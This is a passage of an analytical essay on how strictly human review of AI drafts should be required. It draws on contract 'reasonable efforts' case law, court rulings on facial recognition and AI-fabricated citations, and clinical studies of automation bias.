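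This is a good answer to the charge that "best" must mean "unreasonable", but it makes the lower standard harder to defend. Adams objects that a reasonable attempt can involve several tasks, and he sees no basis for letting a party choose only one. Suppose a reviewer can check the income in a draft benefits decision against payslips or against tax records. If either check would catch every mistake, one is enough. If each catches mistakes that the other misses, and the claim is important, a reasonable reviewer would do both. A reviewer who stopped after one would have made an inadequate effort, not a lesser kind of reasonable one.

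Even Flaux, who drew the English distinction in the Rhodia case, may not hold to it firmly. Adams reports that Flaux told a panel in 2016 that adding "all" to "reasonable endeavours" did not necessarily mean anything.

Adams seems right about how little a single adjective can convey, and Thau about contracts that deliberately use two. But neither would rely on the adjective alone. Adams recommends using only "reasonable efforts" and structuring the rest of the provision to reduce vagueness. Thau recommends defining the phrase and setting objective benchmarks, and he repeats several that Adams has suggested, including the party's past performance, its efforts under other contracts, and industry practice. The first two compare a party with itself, and the third compares it with other firms.

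### Measuring a party against its own projects

A clause is inward-facing if it measures a party's efforts against its own conduct in comparable projects, and outward-facing if it measures them against the conduct of others in its field. The distinction has been especially important in disputes over earnouts, which are extra payments that a buyer owes if the business meets agreed targets after the sale. The buyer controls the business during that time and saves money if the business misses the targets.

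In 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris, a medical robotics company, for $3.4 billion up front and up to $2.35 billion in earnouts, which depended on meeting ten targets. Eight of the targets were clearances from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), mostly for a surgical robot called iPlatform. J&J was already developing its own robot, Verb, and Auris's leaders worried that J&J would treat iPlatform as a rival. They accepted the earnouts only after J&J committed to pursuing the targets.

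In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (Delaware Supreme Court, 2026), the contract required J&J to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to achieve the regulatory targets. It defined these as efforts and resources consistent with J&J's usual practice for "priority medical device products" of similar commercial potential at a similar stage. J&J could consider ten factors, including safety, the difficulty of getting approval, competing products and expected profit. But it could not act with intent to avoid an earnout, or base a decision on what the earnout would cost. The only J&J product that could serve as a comparison was Velys, an orthopaedic surgery robot.

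Within days of the sale, J&J set up a contest between iPlatform and Verb. Over 25 days, eight surgeons tried seven difficult procedures on both robots, and more than 80 Auris staff left their scheduled work to get an early prototype ready. iPlatform won, but J&J then combined the two projects and moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the iPlatform team, although it forecast that this would cause a year's delay. It also dropped Auris's plan to seek clearance for simple operations first and stopped paying staff bonuses for the agreed targets. By the end of 2021 it had shelved iPlatform, and it never paid any of the earnouts.

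The Court of Chancery compared this treatment with that of Velys. J&J had not made Velys compete or merge with another robot, abandoned its regulatory strategy, or changed its team's incentives. The court found a breach and in 2024 awarded more than $1 billion in total. J&J argued on appeal that the ten factors preserved its business judgement, so that concerns about competition or profit could justify each decision. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the factors let J&J choose among reasonable paths to the targets, but not take steps that would predictably undermine those targets in favour of other business aims. On J&J's reading, the word "priority" would have had no effect.

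The clause did leave room for honest mistakes. One target for Monarch, Auris's other robot, depended on a J&J catheter, and a patient had died in a study of the catheter. J&J spent time trying to persuade the FDA that it needed no further trials, failed, and missed the deadline. Auris's side argued that J&J should have started a new study promptly. The trial judge called J&J's efforts flawed in hindsight but still commercially reasonable, because J&J had been trying to reach the target. J&J still had to pay damages for fraud over this target, because its chief executive had described the target as highly certain during negotiations without disclosing the death.

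The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the award for the first iPlatform target. The contract required clearance through the 510(k) route. Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* explains that this route allows swift approval when the FDA has already approved a similar device. After the sale, the FDA decided that iPlatform would first need a more thorough "De Novo" review. The trial judge had treated the two routes as equivalent because the change would have added only about 60 days, and Auris had built a five-month buffer into the schedule. The appeal judges held that the parties had named one route and could have foreseen the change. They were as strict about the wording of the aim as the UK Supreme Court was in its decision on payment in euros.

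J&J still had to seek De Novo clearance where it was necessary for reaching the later targets. Once iPlatform had that clearance, it could count as the "similar device" for its own 510(k) applications. A party can therefore have to take a step that earns no payment in itself, if the aim named in the contract depends on it.

The reversal removed $300 million, which the trial judge had calculated by multiplying the $400 million payment by a 75% chance of approval. The other awards came to about $661 million before interest. Selendy Gay (2026), the firm that represented Auris's former shareholders, puts the final agreed judgment at about $811 million.

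The advantage of an inward-facing clause is that the party knows what it did last time, and most of the evidence is in its own records. The disadvantage is that a party that usually makes little effort owes little under the clause. The word "priority" meant that J&J could not give Auris's products only the effort it gave its average product, but the clause would have protected Auris much less if J&J had also neglected Velys.

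### Measuring a party against others in its field

Alexion, a drug company, bought Syntimmune in 2018 for $400 million up front and $800 million more if it reached eight targets. The Delaware Court of Chancery calls the agreement's efforts clause outward-facing because it required Alexion, for seven years, to make the efforts that a similarly situated company would make.

The law firm Goodwin (2025) recounts that Alexion cut its estimates of the drug's chance of success in two diseases from 30% and 34% to 10%, and ended the programme in December 2021. In September 2024 the court found that Alexion had breached the clause. An important part of the reasoning was that the clause set an objective standard, independent of Alexion's internal business priorities. In the Auris case, J&J's own practice was central because the contract made it the measure, but Alexion could not rely on its own practice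 in the same way.

In June 2025 the court awarded damages, which Goodwin puts at more than $180 million. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Calculating Earnout Damages* (2025) explains that the calculation was probability-weighted and discounted. A low chance of meeting a target therefore reduces the damages, but it does not excuse the party from trying. The case began in 2020 and was still producing rulings in August 2026. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2026) is a letter from the judge on how to calculate interest, the only issue about the final order that the two sides had brought to her.

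An outward-facing clause, which measures a party against comparable companies, stops the party's own bad habits from lowering the standard. But someone has to establish what a comparable company would have done, which is harder where few comparable bodies exist, as with many public agencies. The whole field may also check too little. If most offices that use an AI system approve its drafts after a few seconds, the clause could make that sufficient. A drafter can reduce the risks from both the party's bad habits and the field's by requiring whichever is higher, the party's own practice for important work or good practice elsewhere.

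### How far a party may favour its own finances

Whichever measure a contract uses, a party will want to know how much it can weigh its own costs. American courts often start from *Bloor v Falstaff Brewing* (1979), a federal appeals court decision under New York law. Falstaff had bought an ale brand and promised to use its best efforts to "promote and maintain a high volume of sales", because part of what it owed the seller depended on later sales. Sales dropped, and Bloor sued on the seller's behalf.

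According to Thau, Judge Friendly complained that New York law on best efforts was "far from clear". Friendly held that Falstaff did not have to bankrupt itself and could give "reasonable consideration to its own interests". But Falstaff still lost because it had promised a high volume of sales, and a brewer can often make more profit by spending less and selling less.

Later judges have differed on how much hardship a party must accept. In *Holland Loader v FLSmidth* (2018), the judge thought commercially reasonable efforts required a conscious attempt to reach the goal, but not one that would jeopardise the party's business interests. In a 2010 case on the same phrase, a company argued that performance would cause it severe hardship, and the judge said it should make that argument to a bankruptcy court instead.

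The J&J contract addressed a problem that *Bloor* leaves open by separating the cost of trying from the money saved by failing. J&J could consider a robot's expected profitability, but not the effect on the earnouts. Yet when its chief executive asked why the combined robot project was valued lower than the two separate ones, the chief financial officer replied that the figure improved once they considered what would happen to the earnouts. A benefits agency has a similar incentive when an AI system wrongly refuses a claim, because it saves money if the reviewer misses the error. A duty that lets an agency weigh the cost of checking should not let it count that saving.

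### Results for what a party controls

Some parts of a task do not need an efforts standard. In *Akorn*, the court quoted a treatise on company acquisitions for the principle that parties generally promise specified results for activities within their control, and reserve efforts standards for things that are outside their control or depend on third parties.

Drafters usually follow this principle, but not always. Akorn itself had promised only commercially reasonable efforts to run its business in the ordinary course until the merger, although a company controls most of what it does from day to day. The principle is still a good test for a draft. If a party owes only "reasonable efforts" to do something it could simply do, the phrase gives that party an excuse it probably does not need.

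For human oversight, the principle would divide the duty in two. A deployer decides how many reviewers to employ, how long they get for each draft, and whether a draft can go out unopened, so it could promise results on these. It cannot guarantee that a careful reviewer will notice a mistake in a draft, so a duty of effort makes more sense for catching mistakes.

### Leaving the standard for a court to fill

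Thau accepts that vague terms can make a contract quicker to sign, but he doubts that they save much, since lawyers bargain over the adjective anyway. Vague terms also create risks later, because a judge without a benchmark might accept the bare minimum or impose a view of the bargain that neither side held. Some New York courts will not enforce a promise of best efforts unless the contract gives clear guidelines for measuring those efforts, though most American courts are more lenient.

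The J&J contract contained both an exact rule and a vague standard, and Auris's shareholders lost something from each. The exact rule, which required 510(k) clearance, was easy to apply, but it cost them $300 million when the FDA changed its procedure, even though the change would hardly have delayed the robot. The other standard, "commercially reasonable efforts", was vague despite its long definition. It covered a contest between two robots that nobody would have thought to prohibit in 2019, but enforcing it took 78 days of depositions and a ten-day trial, and the final judgment came almost seven years after the parties signed.

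That delay may be tolerable in a dispute over one robot and hundreds of millions of dollars. But an agency that reviews thousands of AI drafts a week applies its standard every few minutes, and very few of those reviews will reach a judge. An exact rule takes more work to write, but the agency can use it for every draft. If the duty doesn't specify how much checking is required, the manager who sets the reviewers' daily quota will decide that before a judge does.

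## Learning from cases where checks on machine output were judged

Few AI-assisted decisions reach a judge, but in several that did, the problem was a skipped check. These rulings come from equality law, American administrative law and the professional duties of lawyers. None interprets Article 14 of the AI Act, which doesn't apply yet. The judges weren't applying efforts clauses either, so matching these failures to "reasonable" or "all reasonable" efforts requires inference.

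### Facial recognition in South Wales

Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used a live facial recognition system called AFR Locate about 50 times at large public events. Cameras on vans and poles captured the faces of people walking past. The software compared each face with a watchlist, typically of 400 to 800 people, and raised an alert if two faces were similar enough. According to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the force may have scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018, the overwhelming majority belonging to people of no interest to the police.

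A police officer compared the two pictures behind every alert and took no action if they seemed to show different people. Before anyone intervened, at least two people, including one police officer, had to decide to act on the match. This arrangement resembled the two-person rule that the AI Act now sets for remote biometric identification.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, said he had twice been within range of the cameras. He lost in the High Court in 2019 and appealed. One of his grounds was the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, among other aims. The duty concerns how a body reaches its decisions, so a body can breach it by never looking into a risk, even if the risk turns out not to exist. Bridges complained that the force had never found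 out whether the software made more mistakes with some groups than with others.

The High Court had been impressed by the human review of each match. In paragraph 185 of *R (Bridges)*, the appeal judges explained why this "human failsafe" did not discharge the duty. The duty is about process, so a safeguard on the outcome of individual matches was irrelevant. People also make mistakes, particularly when they identify strangers, which is why judges have to warn juries about identification evidence. And the review did not address Bridges's complaint that the force had obtained no information of its own on possible bias.

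The argument about process is specific to this duty, but the other two arguments apply to almost any human review. On one day in December 2017, the system raised ten alerts, two of them false. Officers did not intervene after one of the false alerts, which implies that they did after the other. Even an operator who rejected every false alert could easily fail to notice that the software was producing too many of them for women, because the operator would see them one at a time.

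The force also relied on a police constable's review of 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 false. Men accounted for 124 of the false alerts and women for 84. About 98% of the people in both the correct and the false alerts were "white north European". The constable concluded that he had seen no bias.

The judges did not accept this as an answer, because nobody knew the sex or ethnicity of everyone the cameras had scanned. Suppose 100,000 people had walked past. If half were women, the software would have wrongly flagged 0.17% of the women and 0.25% of the men. If only 20,000 were women, it would have wrongly flagged 0.42% of the women and 0.16% of the men. The 208 false alerts could therefore reflect bias against men or against women. The system deleted unmatched faces immediately to protect privacy, so the force could not work out the totals for each group from live use and would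 have needed a separate test.

A witness from the manufacturer said the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. An expert, Dr Jain, replied that this was not enough to rule out bias, and that he could not assess the software without the data, which the manufacturer kept confidential for commercial reasons. In paragraph 199 of *R (Bridges)*, the judges called the manufacturer's position understandable but held that it did not help the force, whose duty was "non-delegable". They did not decide whether the software was biased. The force failed in its duty because it had never tried to establish, through its own tests or "independent verification", that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The fact that the force was only running a trial did not excuse it, because a trial is when a public body most needs this kind of information.

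The judges concluded in paragraph 201 that the force had "not done all that they reasonably could". The force had not checked the system as a whole, which it could have done by photographing volunteers of both sexes and various ethnicities, putting some of them on a test watchlist, and counting the errors for each group. This test does not require the manufacturer's training data, but it does require a licence that permits testing. It takes far more work than a glance at one alert, but the force would have needed to do it only once per version of the software, while the glances were needed at every event.

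Paragraph 201 is worded almost like an "all reasonable efforts" clause. The force would probably have failed the weaker standard of "reasonable efforts" too. The constable's review was one course of action, but it could not have answered the question. A benefits agency would be in much the same position if a person approved every AI draft but the agency never compared error rates between groups of claimants.

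### Invented research in a government policy

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services rewrote the rules of a programme that funds teenage pregnancy prevention. The new rules required grant recipients to teach "body literacy", meaning an understanding of how a healthy body works. Congress reserves 75% of the programme's money for copying approaches that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, so the department needed evidence.

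Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) examines the seven references the department supplied. Two of the articles did not exist. Three more had real authors but named journals that had never published them, and the closest real articles did not support the department's claims. One reference, for a claim about adolescents' sexual decisions, seems to have been a garbled version of a study of infections among adults with several partners. A lawyer for the plaintiffs discovered this by looking up the references.

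In *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, federal judge Cooper (2026) barred the department from implementing the policy until he makes a final ruling. He called references like these "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" but did not find that anyone had used AI. He did not need to, because American law requires an agency to act and explain itself reasonably, whatever tools its staff use.

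The references were only one of his reasons. He also thought that important terms in the new rules were too vague to follow, and that the department had not explained why it was abandoning methods it had funded for years. Correct references would probably not have changed the ruling. The ruling is also provisional, and the government had barely contested the evidence at that stage.

Still, anyone could have looked up the seven articles in under an hour and read the ones that existed in perhaps half a day. Skipping these checks would breach any efforts standard, because the department seems not to have taken even one reasonable course. Reading the articles matters as much as looking them up. If an official had only replaced each false reference with the nearest real article, every citation would have been genuine, but the department would still have had no evidence.

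Longer documents take more work to check, but a manageable amount. HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* reports that in 2025 journalists found references that appeared to be AI-generated in the White House's "MAHA Report" on children's health. A review counted 522 scientific citations in the first version. At five minutes each, one person could have looked them all up in about 44 hours, a little over a working week, for a report meant to guide national health policy. Other governments have had the same problem. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases of AI fabrications in official or semi-official documents.

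### Lawyers who checked nothing, or only part

Most of the rulings on unchecked AI output concern lawyers. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a database of more than 2,200 incidents in which AI hallucinations (invented material presented as fact) appeared in legal proceedings.

The leading English decision is *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), in which the High Court dealt with two cases of false citations together. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, summarises the decision in its August warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026). The solicitor and barrister in the Ayinde case faced an application to make them pay wasted costs, and the court referred both to their regulators. The court considered a referral "likely to be appropriate" whenever lawyers put false citations before a court, whether or not they used AI. Lawyers remain personally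 responsible for the accuracy of what they submit, and relying on an AI tool is no defence.

This comes close to a duty of result, since one false citation can start a disciplinary inquiry. The SRA also says a solicitor should be assured that every case cited is genuine and relevant, has a citation that others can verify, and advances the argument. The regulator received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the year to July 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI* (2026).

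The Michigan Court of Appeals set a similar requirement in 2026, ruling that lawyers must verify both that their authorities exist and that they support the points they are cited for, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*. The lawyer in that case had cited nonexistent cases at trial and again on appeal, then filed an AI-assisted correction that repeated the same kind of failure.

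A lawyer who checks only that the cited cases exist can still mislead the court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025), a post on an American law blog, reproduces the lawyers' explanation in *Pennantia v Rose Cay*. Lead counsel had confirmed in a legal database that the cases were real and relevant, but nobody had compared the quotations with the opinions "word-for-word". Searching for each quotation in the already open opinion would have taken about a minute.

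Counsel could argue, on Flaux's reading of reasonable endeavours, that confirming the cases was enough because it was one reasonable course. A standard of all reasonable efforts would require more. The case also supports Adams's objection to treating one reasonable course as enough, because the two checks catch different mistakes.

Some checks cost more. In *Arbuckle v Tanner*, someone filed AI-generated court transcripts that carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature. Hopkins recounts in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* that the opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and contacted the transcriber, who had neither made nor certified the documents. Messaging the transcriber takes almost no effort, so a "reasonable efforts" standard would require it once there was any cause for doubt. A second transcript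 costs money, so probably only an "all reasonable efforts" standard would require one, and only in a case that depended on the exact words.

Courts have started to specify the checks they require. *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse* (LaGrone, 2026) reports that lawyers and people representing themselves in Florida must now certify that whatever they cite exists and is accurate, or face sanctions. As with the guarantee in the Rhodia case, specifying the step settles whether it was a reasonable one to require, though a signature doesn't prove that the person looked anything up.

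An internal policy against using AI is not adequate oversight on its own. National Mortgage Professional's *AI Errors Leave Mortgage Trustee Without Brief In Foreclosure Appeal* describes a lawyer who cited four cases she had found with Google's AI search tool without checking them. None of them existed. It was her first appellate brief, and two colleagues were also listed on it. Their firm had a policy against drafting legal documents with AI, and it told the court that it had been "unaware" of what she did. ComplexDiscovery reports that the judges found this "surprising, to say the least". The firm admitted that "further review should have been undertaken". A colleague could have looked up every case in an hour or two, so a firm that let a newcomer's first brief go out unchecked does not seem to have made even reasonable efforts.

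Williams describes a similar failure in *Withers v City of Aberdeen*. The firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output, but a lawyer still filed hallucinated material. Williams blames the policy for not specifying how much verification was required. This criticism is only partly convincing, because "verify" is clear when the question is whether a case exists. A policy needs to specify how much checking is required when the check is longer or more open-ended, such as deciding whether a legal argument has left something out.

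The opposing side often caught these errors. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a New York case in which one party's lawyers sent another party's lawyers a detailed list of the false citations in their brief and asked them to correct it. In another case, the court let a party refile its motion without the invented cases, but ordered that it "shall not replace those citations with new authority or argument". Each side in litigation pays someone to find the other's mistakes. Most people who receive a benefits decision have nobody to do this for them, so the agency's own check may be the only one.

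### A corrected draft that never reached the court

In *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, a Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found fabricated authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them, and prepared a corrected version, but the court received the uncorrected draft. Hopkins, who has worked in policing and risk management in the UK public sector, uses the case to argue that an approval must stay attached to a specific version of a document.

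The story rests on the lawyer's own explanation, but if it is true, the missing check was to compare the file about to go out with the one he had approved. Even if he had caught every error while reading, the wrong file would still have gone out. Comparing the files takes a minute, or no time if the filing system accepts only approved versions.

Failing to send the corrected document would breach even the reasonable efforts standard, since sending it is the obvious next step after correcting it. But requiring efforts is the wrong standard here. *Akorn* suggests that a party should promise a result, rather than efforts, for what it controls, and a lawyer or agency controls which file it sends. A drafter can require the sender to send only the version a reviewer approved.

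A federal court made almost the same mistake. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes Judge Wingate's explanation of an error-ridden order from July 2025, which a law clerk had drafted with help from Perplexity, an AI search tool. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including cite-checking software, but this one went out before that review. The chambers already had a good check but no way to stop anyone from issuing an order before the check was complete. Here too, the chambers could have guaranteed that this would not happen.

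### How much of the work a supervisor should see

Most of the missing checks in the citation cases would have taken minutes or hours, so the judges could condemn the failure to do them without deciding how much of a more time-consuming check is enough. The SRA goes further in its guidance on supervision, updated on 12 June 2026. The SRA (2026) made the changes mainly because of a Court of Appeal judgment on what unqualified staff may do in litigation, so the guidance is mostly about people supervising people. Its two short paragraphs on AI call for "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement".

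The general advice in the SRA's *Effective supervision* is more useful: a supervisor should see enough of a junior's work to be satisfied with its overall quality. The amount depends on how much harm a mistake could do, how much judgement the work needs, and how experienced the junior is. The supervisor might need some awareness of every file when the work is high-risk, but a small sample may be enough for standardised, low-risk work if it includes work the junior did not ask the supervisor to look at.

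This condition on sampling applies well to AI. Some systems send a person only the drafts they score as uncertain. An agency that checks only those drafts will miss mistakes in the rest, much as a supervisor who waits for juniors to ask questions will miss the mistakes they don't suspect.

The SRA also expects firms to consider how many people one supervisor can cope with, and to record the arrangements they chose and their risk-based reasons. It says that putting arrangements in place is "necessary but not sufficient". Two fictional case studies suggest what supervision it would consider adequate or inadequate.

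In one case, six paralegals use a template to advise buyers of new homes on their leases. The developer changes its standard terms, nobody updates the template, and the clients get wrong advice for more than five years. The supervising partner looks only at the difficult questions that the paralegals bring to her. The disciplinary tribunal fines the firm £15,000. The template behaves like a simple automated system because it puts the same error into every letter. Comparing a few letters a month with the leases would have taken an hour or two and exposed the problem.

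In the other case, 12 paralegals send out claims letters under a supervisor who works three days a week, has a background in criminal law, and discusses cases only when someone asks. When the SRA investigates, the firm immediately hires three more full-time lawyers and has supervisors check randomly chosen files from every paralegal each month. The firm still goes before the tribunal and is fined £30,000. The SRA apparently considers the cost of three more lawyers a normal part of proper supervision.

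In both firms the supervisor answered questions, which might barely count as one reasonable course but would not count as all reasonable efforts, since sampling was an obvious further step. The SRA's rules are stricter than the lower standard. Solicitors remain accountable for the work of those they supervise and must supervise it effectively. A firm's compliance officer must take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the firm follows the rules, including those on supervision.

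The SRA accepts less checking of someone with a long record of good work. The comparison with junior staff fails on this point, because a good record is a weaker reason to trust an AI system. As Williams notes, providers keep changing their models, and performance can shift even within one named version. An agency that checks a smaller sample of output after a good year should increase the sample again when the model changes.

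### When a check costs as much as the work

In a 2024 opinion, the American Bar Association similarly advised lawyers to match their checking to the tool and the task, and to check less if earlier testing of the tool gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Williams, who works for a New York appeal court and studied that state's rules and guidance on legal AI, discusses the opinion and argues that almost nobody has such a basis. Researchers have measured how often a few tools fail, but not how serious the failures are or how often reviewers catch them. In place of this evidence, courts and bar associations require training, checklists and signatures.

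Williams distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. An error of commission appears in the output, like an invented case or a misquoted source, so a reviewer can check it against the record. An error of omission is something missing, such as an important precedent or fact, and a reviewer can find it only by redoing the work because nothing in the output indicates it. In a draft benefits decision, a wrong income figure is an error of commission. Failing to mention the claimant's disability is an error of omission, and a reviewer would have to read the whole file to notice it.

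Software can take over some of the checking. Williams reports a 2026 test in which researchers inserted citation errors into legal briefs and had AI systems look for them. The system that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The systems were good at spotting cases that did not exist, which is also the easiest check for a person to do, but poor at spotting real cases that the brief had misdescribed.

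For work that is costly to verify, Williams lists five options:

- decline the task;
- do it without the AI tool;
- split it up, and use the tool only for parts where its reliability is known and the result is checkable;
- use the tool and verify everything, even if that means redoing the work;
- use the tool, verify what is possible, accept the remaining risk, and sign.

Professional rules permit all of these, though some could leave the lawyer liable if something goes wrong. They do not permit relying on the tool without any review.

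A benefits agency must decide claims, and working without the tool means giving up whatever time it saves. Checking all of the tool's output may take more time than the tool saves, as in Hopkins's example of a tool that cuts ten minutes from drafting but adds fifteen minutes of checking by an experienced member of staff. Splitting the task looks more promising. The system could calculate the payment from income records that the agency has already confirmed, while an official assesses the disability.

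Most organisations probably do partial verification, often without having decided to. This can satisfy a duty of reasonable efforts if the agency chooses sensibly what to verify. Under a duty of all reasonable efforts, the agency would also have to show that it could not reasonably have checked the rest or split the task differently. Under either standard, the agency is in a weak position if it has no idea how large the remaining risk is.

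Williams finds good evidence of reliability for only one kind of legal technology, software that sorts documents for disclosure in litigation. Courts have accepted it for more than a decade because the parties can test it on a sample. The set of documents is fixed, experts can establish the right answers for the sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate. Williams argues that AI-written legal documents have none of these advantages.

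Benefits decisions have at least some of them. Each is a yes or no, or an amount of money, and experienced officials can decide a sample of claims again from the original files. An agency that handles thousands of similar claims can measure how many drafts are wrong and how many errors its reviewers miss, which a lawyer writing a single brief cannot do. But the error rate cannot be the whole standard, because a low rate does not help a claimant whom the agency wrongly refused.

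## Estimating what a human check will catch

An agency that pays people to check AI drafts needs to know the detection rate, which is the share of wrong drafts that reviewers catch, and how often reviewers spoil a correct draft. The override rate, which is the share of drafts that reviewers change or reject for any reason, combines the two, so a high override rate could mean that reviewers catch many errors or that they interfere with correct drafts.

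In the invented benefits agency, reviewers caught 40% of wrong drafts in 5 minutes and 90% in 30 minutes. Most real measurements come from medicine, where researchers can often establish the right answer. The results vary widely. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists reached the right answer in a fifth of the cases where the AI was wrong. In another, radiologists rejected roughly 70% of a language model's wrong diagnoses.

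### Wrong output and silent systems

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the standard definitions from psychology. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not raise it. An official who signs a wrongly drafted refusal makes a commission error. An official who never opens a claim with missing medical evidence, because the system failed to flag it, makes an omission error. Williams uses the same terms for faults in a document, but here they describe the reviewer's mistakes.

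Reading every draft gives an official a chance to avoid commission errors. Omission errors are harder to avoid because someone has to look for problems the system did not flag. Nearly all the experiments that follow test commission errors, so they are a poor guide to how an office would perform if its staff opened only the files a system flagged.

Workload is the most obvious cause of missed errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get less time for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, which are less valid on average. This evidence is about hurried review in general, not review of AI output.

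Trust is another cause, since people defer to a system that has usually been right. Fluent writing may add to this trust. Naito notes that people tend to believe text that is easy to process, and that language models write fluently whether or not they are accurate. But *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of research on AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that directly tested whether fluency makes automation bias worse. The difficulty of checking has more support as a cause. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), people defer more when an output is harder to corroborate.

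Rejecting a draft also takes more work than accepting one. An official can accept with one click, but one who rejects a draft may have to write reasons, redo the work and explain the delay to a manager. The override log that the ICO expects is useful, but it makes accepting even more attractive if officials never have to give reasons for accepting a draft.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, stress that automation bias comes from individuals, their motivation and their organisation as well as from the system's design. *Automation Bias als Rechtsproblem*, FernUniversität in Hagen's summary of a German research project, sorts the causes into how hard the system is to verify, how able the user is to verify it, and the working conditions. The summary also says that strength in one does not offset weakness in another. This is plausible for a benefits office, where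 a well-trained official with plenty of time still cannot check an income figure without seeing the payslips.

### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

Researchers at Peking University Third Hospital asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn ligament in 200 knee scans. Each clinician read all the scans twice, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without it, in random order and two weeks apart. Because the same people read the same scans both ways, the researchers could identify the judgements that the AI had changed.

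With the AI, the clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. Across 8,000 readings, the AI corrected 833 mistakes and led a clinician away from the right answer 132 times. Those 132 errors were almost half of the remaining mistakes.

The paper's figures also yield a detection rate. The AI was wrong in about 9% of the readings. When clinicians saw the wrong diagnosis, they still gave the right answer in 67% of these readings, compared with 77% when they read the same scans alone. After seeing the AI's answer, they abandoned about a quarter of the correct judgements they had made alone on these scans.

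This is still a good result for human review. The AI alone would have been wrong about 9% of the time and the clinicians alone about 13%, but together they were wrong less than 4% of the time. The setting was also favourable, because the clinicians answered one narrow question with all the evidence in front of them and knew they were taking part in a test. Two of the researchers worked for a medical AI company, and three held a related patent.

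After the test, the researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all of them denied that the AI had misled them. An agency that asks its reviewers whether they over-rely on the system should therefore give little weight to their answers.

### Doctors with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

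The physicians given error-free recommendations chose the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points. Only half of the cases contained a planted error, so accuracy on those cases probably fell by about twice as much.

The other group received good advice rather than no advice, so the difference between the groups combines the harm from bad recommendations with the loss of good ones. A physician who spotted a planted error and then worked alone could still have done worse than a colleague who had the right answer on the screen. The trial is therefore strong evidence that wrong advice is harmful, but it does not show exactly how often physicians caught the errors.

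*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to one. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis as a bare answer, as a ranked list of five possibilities with short justifications, or with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in place, so the wrong advice was the kind a model really produces.

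Radiologists who saw an answer with only a few words around it adopted a wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether those words were accurate. With step-by-step reasoning, the figure was 30%. With a list of five diagnoses, they adopted a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of options creates an illusion of completeness, so doctors stop looking for a diagnosis that is missing from it. A benefits system that lists three possible grounds for refusal might have the same effect on the official using it.

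The worst figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* reports. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 19.8% of the time, and the most experienced 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how well any actual product works.

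| Reviewers and task | Share of advice that was wrong | Result when advice was wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 clinicians, knee scans | About 9% | 67% right | 77% right when they read the same scans alone |
| 101 radiologists, mixed cases | 20% to 35%, depending on the format | 25% to 31% adopted it, or 63% to 80% with a list of five | 75% to 94% adopted correct advice |
| 27 radiologists, mammograms | 30% after the first ten | 20% to 46% right, rising with experience | 80% to 82% right when the advice was right |
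| 44 physicians, written cases | 50% in the group with planted errors | 76% right across all six cases | 91% right with error-free advice |

No agency should assume that its own staff would match the figures in this table. The tasks differ too much, and the reviewers were doctors working in their own profession. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also much weaker than current models, which probably make fewer mistakes that a doctor would notice at once.

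### When reviewers reject good advice

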